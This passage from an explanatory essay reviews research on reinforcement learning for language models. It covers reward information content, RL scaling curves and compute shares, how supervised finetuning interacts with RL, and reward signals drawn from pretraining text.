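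The post's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that the few bits from rewards all concern the task, while most of the bits in text do not. In a page of worked mathematics, the next-token objective also trains the model to match the author's phrasing and layout, and the resulting gradients can outweigh those that would help it get the answer right. If the amount of information per token mattered most, training a model on its own successful outputs by next-token prediction should beat reinforcement learning, but the post reports that it usually does worse.

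*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and tests it. In reward-based training, the model generates several answers to each problem, and most of the differences between them are noise. Over many samples, features that go with correct answers keep receiving positive updates, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Supervised finetuning on a single example answer has no other answers to compare it with, so it has to treat every token as equally important.

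One experiment tested how small an update could be by reducing LoRA to a handful of trainable numbers, each of which shifts many of the model's weights in a fixed direction. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Trainable parameters | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76 | 76 |
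| 13 | 83 | 91 |
| 120 | 84 | 95 |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training provided up to 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards, each carrying at most one bit, so the update kept only a tiny fraction of that information. Supervised finetuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model starts at 76% on GSM8K, but the paper also cites a score of 88.2% for the same model from another study, so the lower score may partly reflect the prompt or the expected answer format. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their supervised runs used answers from outside the model, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might have produced different results.

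Reward training can also correct the model's own mistakes. A model might tend to begin the egg problem with "Seven tens are 60". The corpus may not contain that line or show what follows from it, but the error does appear in the model's rollouts, and reward training makes it less likely. A passage with many more bits can therefore lack the correction that a particular model needs.

Developers can also provide more feedback per rollout. A score from 0 to 10 carries up to 3.5 bits, and separate checks on 20 steps carry up to 20 bits. Ord expects finer scores to have limited benefit, because a model may not extract more than a few useful bits from them. Separate checks require a person or another program to judge every step.

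A stronger model can give feedback on every token. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) found that reinforcement learning with very few trainable parameters often gave poor results because rewards were sparse. Its researchers first trained a full-sized teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained a small update to a student model so that the student matched the teacher's predictions on text it had generated. The student gets feedback on every token of its own output, but this method needs a capable teacher.

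AlphaGo Zero also had dense feedback, but it had to run a search before every move to get it. On a full-sized board, the search selected one of up to 362 choices, including passing, so each selection provided up to 8.5 bits in addition to the result of the game. Go therefore shows that a program can learn from scratch with a much richer signal than one bit per game, and a language model would need a comparable source of feedback.

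These replies are strongest when a model already has most of the required ability. Thirteen numbers can change the behavior of a model that has learned arithmetic and English, but they are too few to store either subject. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with Patel that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a useful level, and states that reinforcement learning cannot teach language from scratch because that takes too many bits.

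### Where the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance improves with more reinforcement learning in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them regularly on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

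where C is the computing used, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling. At C_mid, the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.70. At that B, a model has made 91% of its possible gain at four times C_mid and 98% at ten times, so another tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 2%. A power law, the type of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, wrongly predicted that the same run would eventually reach 100%.

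The ceiling depends on how the reinforcement learning is set up. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers made the generating and training copies of the model agree more closely and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model approached it. The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, which the runs went through several times, so new problems might allow further gains.

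Pretraining also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. All the runs started from pretrained models that had also gone through supervised finetuning, on about 32 billion tokens in the main setup, so the curves don't show how long a model with random weights would take to start improving.

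Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from charts OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. He estimates that raising accuracy on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model generate longer answers achieves the same rise with 100 times as much computing per answer. Through a longer chain of rough estimates, he concludes that matching the gain from one generation of GPT pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

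Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also points out that better algorithms change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

On the S-shaped curve with a B of 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute, whereas Ord's figure is 10,000 times. The two are not directly comparable, because the first measures progress towards a ceiling of 64.5% on problems like those in training. But the difference is a further reason for caution, since it shows how much an estimate depends on the test, the model and the part of the curve.

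### How much developers spend on reinforcement learning

Developers rarely publish the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI disclosed a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3, which is not enough information to calculate the share. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI presented a chart that Ord interprets as showing equal compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining.

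The highest figure is second-hand. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post from May, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. The post claims that leading developers in general now use more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that.

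Outside estimates are even less certain. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet spending equally on the two stages but were probably close. The SemiAnalysis industry report *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from later training.

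Even an accurate figure for reinforcement learning's share of compute can mislead, because it usually covers only the training of the finished model. In a separate analysis of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small part of each company's research and development compute. The rest includes experiments, and a company could use a much larger or smaller share of that compute for reinforcement learning than it does in the final run. Wilhelm recommends reporting the compute used for rollouts, updates and rewards as well as the total.

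When developers use a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning, it shows that they expect it to be a good use of additional computing once they have a pretrained model. By then, pretraining has raised the success rate enough to make rollouts informative. At a success rate of 2%, one rollout carries about 6,600 times as much information as at one in a million. Composer 1.5 would be evidence for replacing pretraining only if Cursor had got similar results without the base model.

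The two stages may increase each other's value. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to calculate the best division of a computing budget between pretraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining received the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share rose and then fell as the total budget grew. Better pretraining made a larger share for reinforcement learning worthwhile. The simplified model cannot predict the right proportions for a real language model, but it shows how good pretraining can lead to a rising share for reinforcement learning.

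## Does earlier supervised training help or limit reinforcement learning?

A good base model makes reinforcement learning much more efficient, but it could also limit what the reward stage finds, as Han and colleagues fear. Experiments on language models show that a narrow supervised finetuning stage can have this limiting effect. The evidence so far mostly suggests that broad pretraining does not, although the experiments used problems that people already know how to solve.

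### The vector experiment

Han and colleagues tested their hypothesis on language models with a small geometry task. Each question gives one vector and asks which of four others is orthogonal (at right angles) to it. Two vectors are orthogonal if multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives zero. For (−2, −1, 0), the right choice is (0, 0, 2), because (−2 × 0) + (−1 × 0) + (0 × 2) = 0.

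One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went through 31 steps of reinforcement learning. A second copy first went through supervised finetuning on 100 questions with answers, then through the same 31 steps. The table shows percent accuracy on the training questions and on 100 new ones.

| Training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88 | 89 |
| Supervised finetuning | 100 | 82 |
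| Supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning | 100 | 80 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94 | 93 |

Supervised finetuning caused nearly all of the drop, and the reward stage did not reverse it. The example answers gave the correct option without showing any multiplication, and after training on them the model stopped working through the problem. In the sample response from Han and colleagues, the model was asked to think step by step but wrote only "solution: (d)".

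Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already generates, and this model no longer generated any steps. It also answered every training question correctly, so if the reward stage reused those questions, nearly all the rollouts for a question earned the same reward, leaving almost no gradient.

In the supervised stage, the model went through the same 100 examples 100 times, which Han and colleagues acknowledge is a lot. After 20 passes it got only 62% of the new questions right, so learning to answer without showing its working initially made it far worse. More repetition only partly made up for this. With 100 test questions, the 13-point gap between the two reward-trained copies is probably real, but the four-point gain from reinforcement learning alone is only about one standard error.

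Both copies started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already pretrained on text and taught to follow instructions. Han and colleagues also designed the task so that this model would sometimes reason correctly, which gave reinforcement learning some correct reasoning to reinforce. The more successful copy therefore also depended on earlier supervised training. The experiment shows that training on bare answers can stop a capable model from reasoning, but it cannot show that pretraining does the same.

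### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped supervised finetuning on a much larger scale when it made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), all the rewards came from fixed rules that compared final answers, ran code and checked that the model had separated its reasoning from its answer.

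DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the model's reasoning as strong, so this model did not need a separate set of human examples to reason. However, its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training text, which was mostly in English and Chinese. A rule that checks only the answer and format gives the same reward whichever language the reasoning is in.

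DeepSeek fixed these problems in the finished R1 by bringing back supervised finetuning. It first finetuned the model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the model, kept the best, mixed them with material that did not involve reasoning, and finetuned the model on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

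DeepSeek said it brought supervised finetuning back in R1 to improve readability and general usefulness, so R1 is not evidence that a model needs supervised finetuning to reason well. R1-Zero is also weak evidence for reward-based pretraining, because its base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

Bansal and colleagues measured how much pretraining a model needs before reward becomes useful. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them from mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in three main ways: reinforcement learning alone, supervised finetuning alone, and supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning.

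The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which is modelled partly on GSM8K and partly on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Each rollout received a reward for a correct final answer and a partial reward of 0.1 for the right format. Each run continued until performance levelled off.

Reinforcement learning applied after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, less than a tenth of the full run, raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for dividing compute between model size and data, would give a model of this size about 20 billion tokens. Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain the gain, because the copy without reinforcement learning had eight solved examples in its prompt and the trained one had none.

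The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed when Bansal and colleagues changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The training reward did not reveal one of these failures, because it rose almost exactly as in the successful run. But the reward on held-out problems stopped at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting, and on GSM8K, pass@1 barely improved and pass@32 got worse.

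These failures disappeared by 10 billion tokens. From then on, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised finetuning alone on pass@1 and matched supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning. The three methods were about equal on pass@8 and pass@32. The reward-trained copies never saw worked solutions to the training problems, but by 10 billion tokens they had trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning could therefore build on methods from that text, much as Tsilivis and colleagues' theory predicts for worked solutions that are rare in the training data.

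#### When supervised finetuning did better

In the comparison so far, supervised finetuning used one solution per problem. OpenMathInstruct contains about 23 per problem. With all of them, supervised finetuning alone now had the highest pass@8 and pass@32, while adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave the best pass@1. Training on many different solutions gave the model a wider range of methods than it found through its own attempts. Bansal and colleagues consider this an ideal case, because people or stronger models would have to write all those solutions.

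Reinforcement learning alone was also weaker on MATH. It improved the early copies, but they stayed behind those that had supervised finetuning first. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text and another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning.

The larger model was better than the smaller one before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from it. The extra text made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. With that text, reinforcement learning alone matched supervised finetuning alone on MATH and came closer to supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning.

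This result weakens the contrast between reward and supervision. The extra text included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so Bansal and colleagues had partly moved the worked solutions from finetuning into pretraining. The model still had to learn from solutions but no longer needed a separate finetuning stage to do so.

They also tested whether more attempts could make up for a weak start. Using a fully trained model, they compared 5 and 64 rollouts per problem on two sets of problems, one easy for the model and one hard. Final performance was about the same with either number of rollouts on both sets. Training with 64 rollouts needed fewer problems but much more computing, especially on the hard set. A larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain a success, but in this experiment it was more effective to use the same computing on more problems.

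#### Effects outside mathematics

Supervised finetuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether it used one solution per problem or all the solutions. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged. This is likely because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to generate, while supervised finetuning trains it to write in another style.

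Bansal and colleagues then combined reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning. At each step, they used separate optimisers to calculate one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of worked solutions, both starting from the same weights, and applied the average. Among the recipes with one solution per problem, this had the highest pass@32 at every stage of pretraining, and it kept the general benchmark scores. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone, so it suits developers who can sample many answers and check them more than those who need a single reliable answer.

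These results are good evidence for using reward earlier, but they do not show that a model could skip training on text. The earliest successful runs started after 4 billion tokens, and success at that point depended on luck. The experiments also used models of at most 4 billion parameters and unusually mathematical text.

### A defence of the standard order

Many researchers have combined supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning, often reporting better results than from running the two stages in sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues found that faults in widely used training software made several of these comparisons unfair (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

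The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, a training program often divides a batch into smaller portions and adds up their gradients before changing the model's weights. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first portion and silently dropped the rest. A second fault, in other software, gave short and long answers the wrong relative weight. Fixing both raised a supervised model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The blended methods used different training software, so the DeepSpeed fault weakened only the models they were compared with.

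The table shows average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks after the corrections. The Qwen column covers six benchmarks and the Llama column five.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best published blended method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the sequence scored 55.6% on Qwen and used about half as much compute as LUFFY, a method that mixes worked solutions into the model's own rollouts.

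This is partly because Qwen2.5-Math had much more mathematics in its pretraining than Llama. When Llama started reinforcement learning after supervised finetuning, about 60% of its rollouts already earned a reward. With the two blended methods that Limozin and colleagues reran on Llama, that share started near zero and never passed 30%. Supervised finetuning gave Llama the early successes that its pretraining had not, just as the extra mathematical text did for Bansal and colleagues' small model.

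The supervised stage also did not permanently limit what the Qwen model could learn. After that stage, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, about what guessing among four options would give. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone then raised the score to 40.6%. There was no such recovery in the vector experiment, where the reward stage changed almost nothing.

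However, the study's main comparisons do not include a model that went straight to reinforcement learning. They show that two separate stages worked better than the blended methods, but not that supervised finetuning was better than skipping it. Bansal and colleagues did make that comparison, using software unaffected by DeepSpeed's fault. Early versions of that software did contain the smaller fault, which may have slightly weakened their supervised models.

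Limozin and colleagues' supervised data is also very different from Han and colleagues'. It contained about 46,000 problems with long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had generated and a program had checked. DeepSeek-R1 had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the supervised stage trained the model on reasoning that another model had learned partly from reward. Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their results support supervised finetuning on good reasoning for that subject alone.

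### Does reward add abilities or make them more reliable?

If reinforcement learning can only make existing solutions more likely, the base model limits what the standard pipeline can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They used several Qwen and Llama models and tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

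The reward-trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@256 when it makes the model more reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

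Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 problems from a collection of competition-level problems. The table gives the results, in percent, on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Steps of GRPO | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
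| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training for too long on a small set of problems.

Results from other algorithms also suggest that narrowing is not inevitable. Of the six that Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. All six exceeded it on MATH500, a selection from MATH, but the largest gain was little more than a point. These figures are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning added few new solutions than that it removed many.

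The same pattern appears in the particular problems that each model solved. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the reward-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the reward-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may get a mathematics answer right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program had to pass a set of tests.

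#### What seems to cause the limit

Yue and colleagues explain their results much as Han and colleagues would, by saying that pretraining both helps and limits exploration. Most attempts that depart from the patterns learned in pretraining are nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards those patterns.

Their remedies are different, though. They recommend better exploration methods and tasks in which a model acts over several turns and responds to feedback. They also suggest starting reinforcement learning from a distilled model, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

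Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions, and the distilled model's pass@k was higher than the base model's at every number of attempts tested. This training was supervised finetuning, which harmed the model in the vector experiment but helped here, where the training data were detailed solutions from a better model.

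Han and colleagues' Go experiment used a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues ran most of their training without one. When they added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This supports Han and colleagues' concern about the penalty, but not their concern about pretraining itself.

### Did supervised finetuning cause the sharpening?

Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning limits exploration, probably because the model has already seen solutions to the same problems. In their experiments, supervised finetuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues describe. When reinforcement learning came directly after pretraining, both measures rose.

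That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in mathematics, and pass@k at high values of k still did not improve. Bansal and colleagues measured only up to 32 attempts, while the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than that to catch up. Bansal and colleagues' small model might show the same crossover at 256 attempts.

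The models were also at very different stages of training. Yue and colleagues' Qwen model could solve 96.2% of MATH500 in 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning, so it had almost no room to improve. Bansal and colleagues' early copies solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, and they could still learn much from reward that the finished Qwen models had already learned.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tested this explanation with models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. A problem might ask for the number of animals in a zoo, given clues about the elephants elsewhere. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths. A response counted as correct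 only if every step and the answer were right.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The largest improvement was 42%.

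The study concludes that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has not already covered a task and the training problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably. It recommends training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as the model improves. Han and colleagues propose increasing the difficulty of their synthetic tasks in a similar way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

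These gains show that reward can do more than sharpen existing abilities, but the new ability was limited. The models learned to combine familiar operations in longer sequences and did not have to discover any that were missing from the pretraining text.

### How much the model must already know

Another experiment in the same study shows that a model may need to know little before reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, such as zoos, and on only the simplest problems in a second setting. They varied the amount of pretraining data from the second setting, then used reinforcement learning on problems from both.

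Reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning worked even for problems with 20 operations, although the models had seen nothing longer than two operations in that setting during pretraining. The 1% share raised pass@128 by as much as 60% compared with too little exposure. One per cent of the pretraining data is still about 100 million tokens.

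This result favors the standard pipeline, because a corpus can contain many subjects in small amounts and reward can develop the model's ability in them later. It is also a reason to doubt reward-based pretraining. Training with reward failed when these models had almost no experience of a new setting, even though they had already mastered the same operations in another. A model with random weights would start without that mastery or any experience of the new setting.

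The researchers also tested mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction between pretraining and reinforcement learning that focuses on the kind of problem used in the reward stage. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Narrow supervised training therefore helped later exploration in this case, but its examples showed every step, unlike the answers in the vector experiment.

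The chess study *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found, in models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that a model's loss at the end of pretraining predicts how well it performs after reinforcement learning. Loss is a convenient measure, but Chen and colleagues' work on coverage showed that it may not reflect whether a model still gives good answers enough probability. Bansal and colleagues used a more direct measure, the base model's pass@k on the task itself, and found that models that started with a higher pass@k generally finished with a higher one.

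### Narrow finetuning and broad pretraining

All the supervised stages in these experiments used next-token prediction, so the objective alone cannot explain why some helped and one did harm. The content of the training text seems to matter more. Han and colleagues trained on answers alone, and their model stopped reasoning. Limozin and colleagues used long solutions, and *Interplay* used complete steps. Both kinds of text gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

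The variety of the training data also matters. The vector model trained on the same 100 examples 100 times, until it responded in a single way. Bansal and colleagues' finetuning data was much larger but consisted entirely of mathematics, and the model did worse on general benchmarks. Their pretraining text came from many sources and gave the model several ways of answering the same question. Much of that text was probably passive data in Han and colleagues' sense, but it also included enough worked mathematics for rollouts to contain some reasoning.

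Broad pretraining might limit a model to human methods, even though it does not stop the model from reasoning. If this limit were a serious problem in ordinary mathematics, models with more pretraining should gain less from reward or end up worse. Bansal and colleagues and the chess study found neither. More relevant text and a lower pretraining loss were associated with better results after reinforcement learning.

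But school and competition mathematics is a poor test for this harm, because the methods people write down already work well there. Han and colleagues' hypothesis is about methods that people have not found or rarely record. The small-board Go experiment came closer to testing it, though it applied a KL penalty only to the agents that had learned from human games.

A better test for language models would use a task on which a familiar method earns some reward and an unfamiliar one earns more. Researchers could pretrain models on increasing amounts of text, apply the same reinforcement learning without a penalty, and count how often each model finds the better method. If models pretrained on more text found it less often, pretraining itself would be the likely cause.

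## Can the pretraining text itself supply the reward?

Ordinary text can supply a reward if a model generates a chain of thought before predicting the next piece of a document, because the real continuation shows whether the thought helped. Reinforcement learning could then in principle use any web page, not only problems with checkable answers. Several groups have improved language models this way since 2025. However, their models had all already learned from a large amount of text, and part of the reported gain may come from learning to answer test questions in the expected form.

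Quiet-STaR, an early example published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2024, rewarded a model for generating rationales that made the following text easier to predict. Dong and colleagues object that a model can exploit this reward by repeating the expected token inside the rationale. Their own method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, has the model state its prediction explicitly and rewards it if the prediction is correct.

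### Reasoning about the next token

In Dong and colleagues' method, each training example is a truncated passage. The model generates a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the passage reads "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases", with one token per word. The predictions "size" and "size and" both get a reward of 1, while "siz" and "magnitude" get 0, even though "magnitude" makes equally good sense. A longer prediction gets no extra reward for being correct and has more chances to be wrong, so the model has no incentive to predict more than one token.

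Most tokens are easy to predict, and reasoning about them would waste compute. Dong and colleagues therefore ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model over the text first and kept only the positions where its predictions were uncertain. This filter cannot separate tokens that require reasoning from arbitrary ones, such as the numbers that begin each sum in "5+3=8;2+1=3".

The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, 200 of which served as a test set. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and used GRPO without a KL penalty, with eight rollouts per passage. The main run took 1,000 steps of 256 passages each, or about 2 million rollouts in total.

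The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly on the test set, in percent.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong and colleagues), reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

"Easy" is relative here, because all three groups leave out the most predictable tokens. The 3.3% in the second row is also a misleading starting point, because the model had never learned to reason about single tokens. In a separate test, rewording the prompt doubled its success rate from 3% to 6%. Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% therefore came from learning an unfamiliar task.

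The more meaningful gain is from 41.6% to 45.1%, and it required a chain of thought for every predicted token. Ordinary next-token training on the same problems might have produced some of that gain, but Dong and colleagues do not report prediction accuracy for a model trained that way.

#### Results after further reinforcement learning

Dong and colleagues then tested whether their model was a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained it on 256 problems with checkable answers and tested it on another 200. The table gives accuracy in percent.

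| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model with more next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Starting model with Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong and colleagues) | 56.3 | 58.3 |

The final lead of 5.6 points corresponds to about 11 of the 200 questions. Nearly all of it existed before the final reinforcement learning stage, which added 1.5 points to the starting model and 2.0 to the model that had first received Dong and colleagues' training. This suggests that their training improved the model's problem solving, but there is little sign that it made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

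The collapse to 10.7% resembles the result of Han and colleagues' vector experiment. The starting model solved problems with long chains of thought, while the training text contained much shorter solutions written by people. Learning to imitate them probably stopped the model from reasoning at length, which makes next-token training on such text a weak control for such a model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answers would have been a stronger control, and the OmniMATH problems come with the solutions it needs, but the paper reports no such run.

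Accuracy also improved somewhat outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 68.9% to 71.1% when both models reasoned before answering. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, it rose from 36.1% to 39.0%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and a model that could already reason, so their experiments don't show whether the method works on an ordinary base model.

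### Rewarding a better prediction

NVIDIA's method, *RLP*, was designed for base models and gives a graded reward. The model generates a thought c and then assigns a probability to the token x that really comes next. A second copy of the model, which changes more slowly, assigns a probability to the same token without seeing the thought. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

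where p belongs to the current model and p̄ to the slow copy. The reward is positive when the thought makes the real token more likely.

Suppose the text contains a question about how many eggs seven boxes hold, followed by "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs." The copy gives "84" a probability of 0.20, and the model generates four thoughts before that token.

| Thought | Probability of "84" | Reward | Advantage |
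|---|---|---|---|
| Seven twelves are 84 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +2.08 |
| A number should come next | 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.53 |
| The boxes are probably cardboard | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.23 |
| Seven twelves are 74 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −2.84 |

The average reward is −0.17. The algorithm computes each thought's advantage by subtracting this average from its reward and multiplying the difference by 4/3, which corrects for the thought's own contribution to the average. Training then makes the tokens of the first three thoughts more likely and those of the fourth less likely.

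The useless remark about cardboard becomes slightly more likely because it did less harm than the mistake. The NVIDIA team argues that this is sound even when every thought makes the prediction worse, since shifting probability from more harmful thoughts to less harmful ones still raises the expected reward. Over many samples, a remark that never helps would lose probability to calculations that do.

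#### What the reward measures

Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(x) over the tokens that actually follow a context, where q(x) is the probability the model gave each one. It is the quantity that supervised pretraining tries to make small. Since the reward is a difference between two log-probabilities, averaging it gives

average reward = cross-entropy without the thought − cross-entropy with the thought

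A thought therefore has a positive average reward exactly when it improves the prediction of real text, which may contain mistakes. Suppose 90% of the documents with this context continue with "84" and 10% with the misprint "74". Without a thought, the copy gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. A correct calculation that raises "84" to 0.98 and lowers "74" to 0.001 gets a reward of +0.49 on documents with "84" but −4.61 on those with "74". Its average reward is −0.02, even though it is correct. A thought that leads to more cautious probabilities of 0.88 and 0.10 has an average reward of +0.34.

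The logarithm also penalizes unfounded confidence. If a story could continue equally well with "yes" or "no", a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average log-probability of −0.69. If a thought raises one of them, chosen at random, to 0.98, the average falls to −1.97. Repeating a guess inside the thought therefore raises the average reward only when the guess is well founded. Dong and colleagues' reward depends on whether a prediction is right or wrong, so it is highest for a model that always predicts the most common continuation. RLP's reward instead favours probabilities close to the real frequencies.

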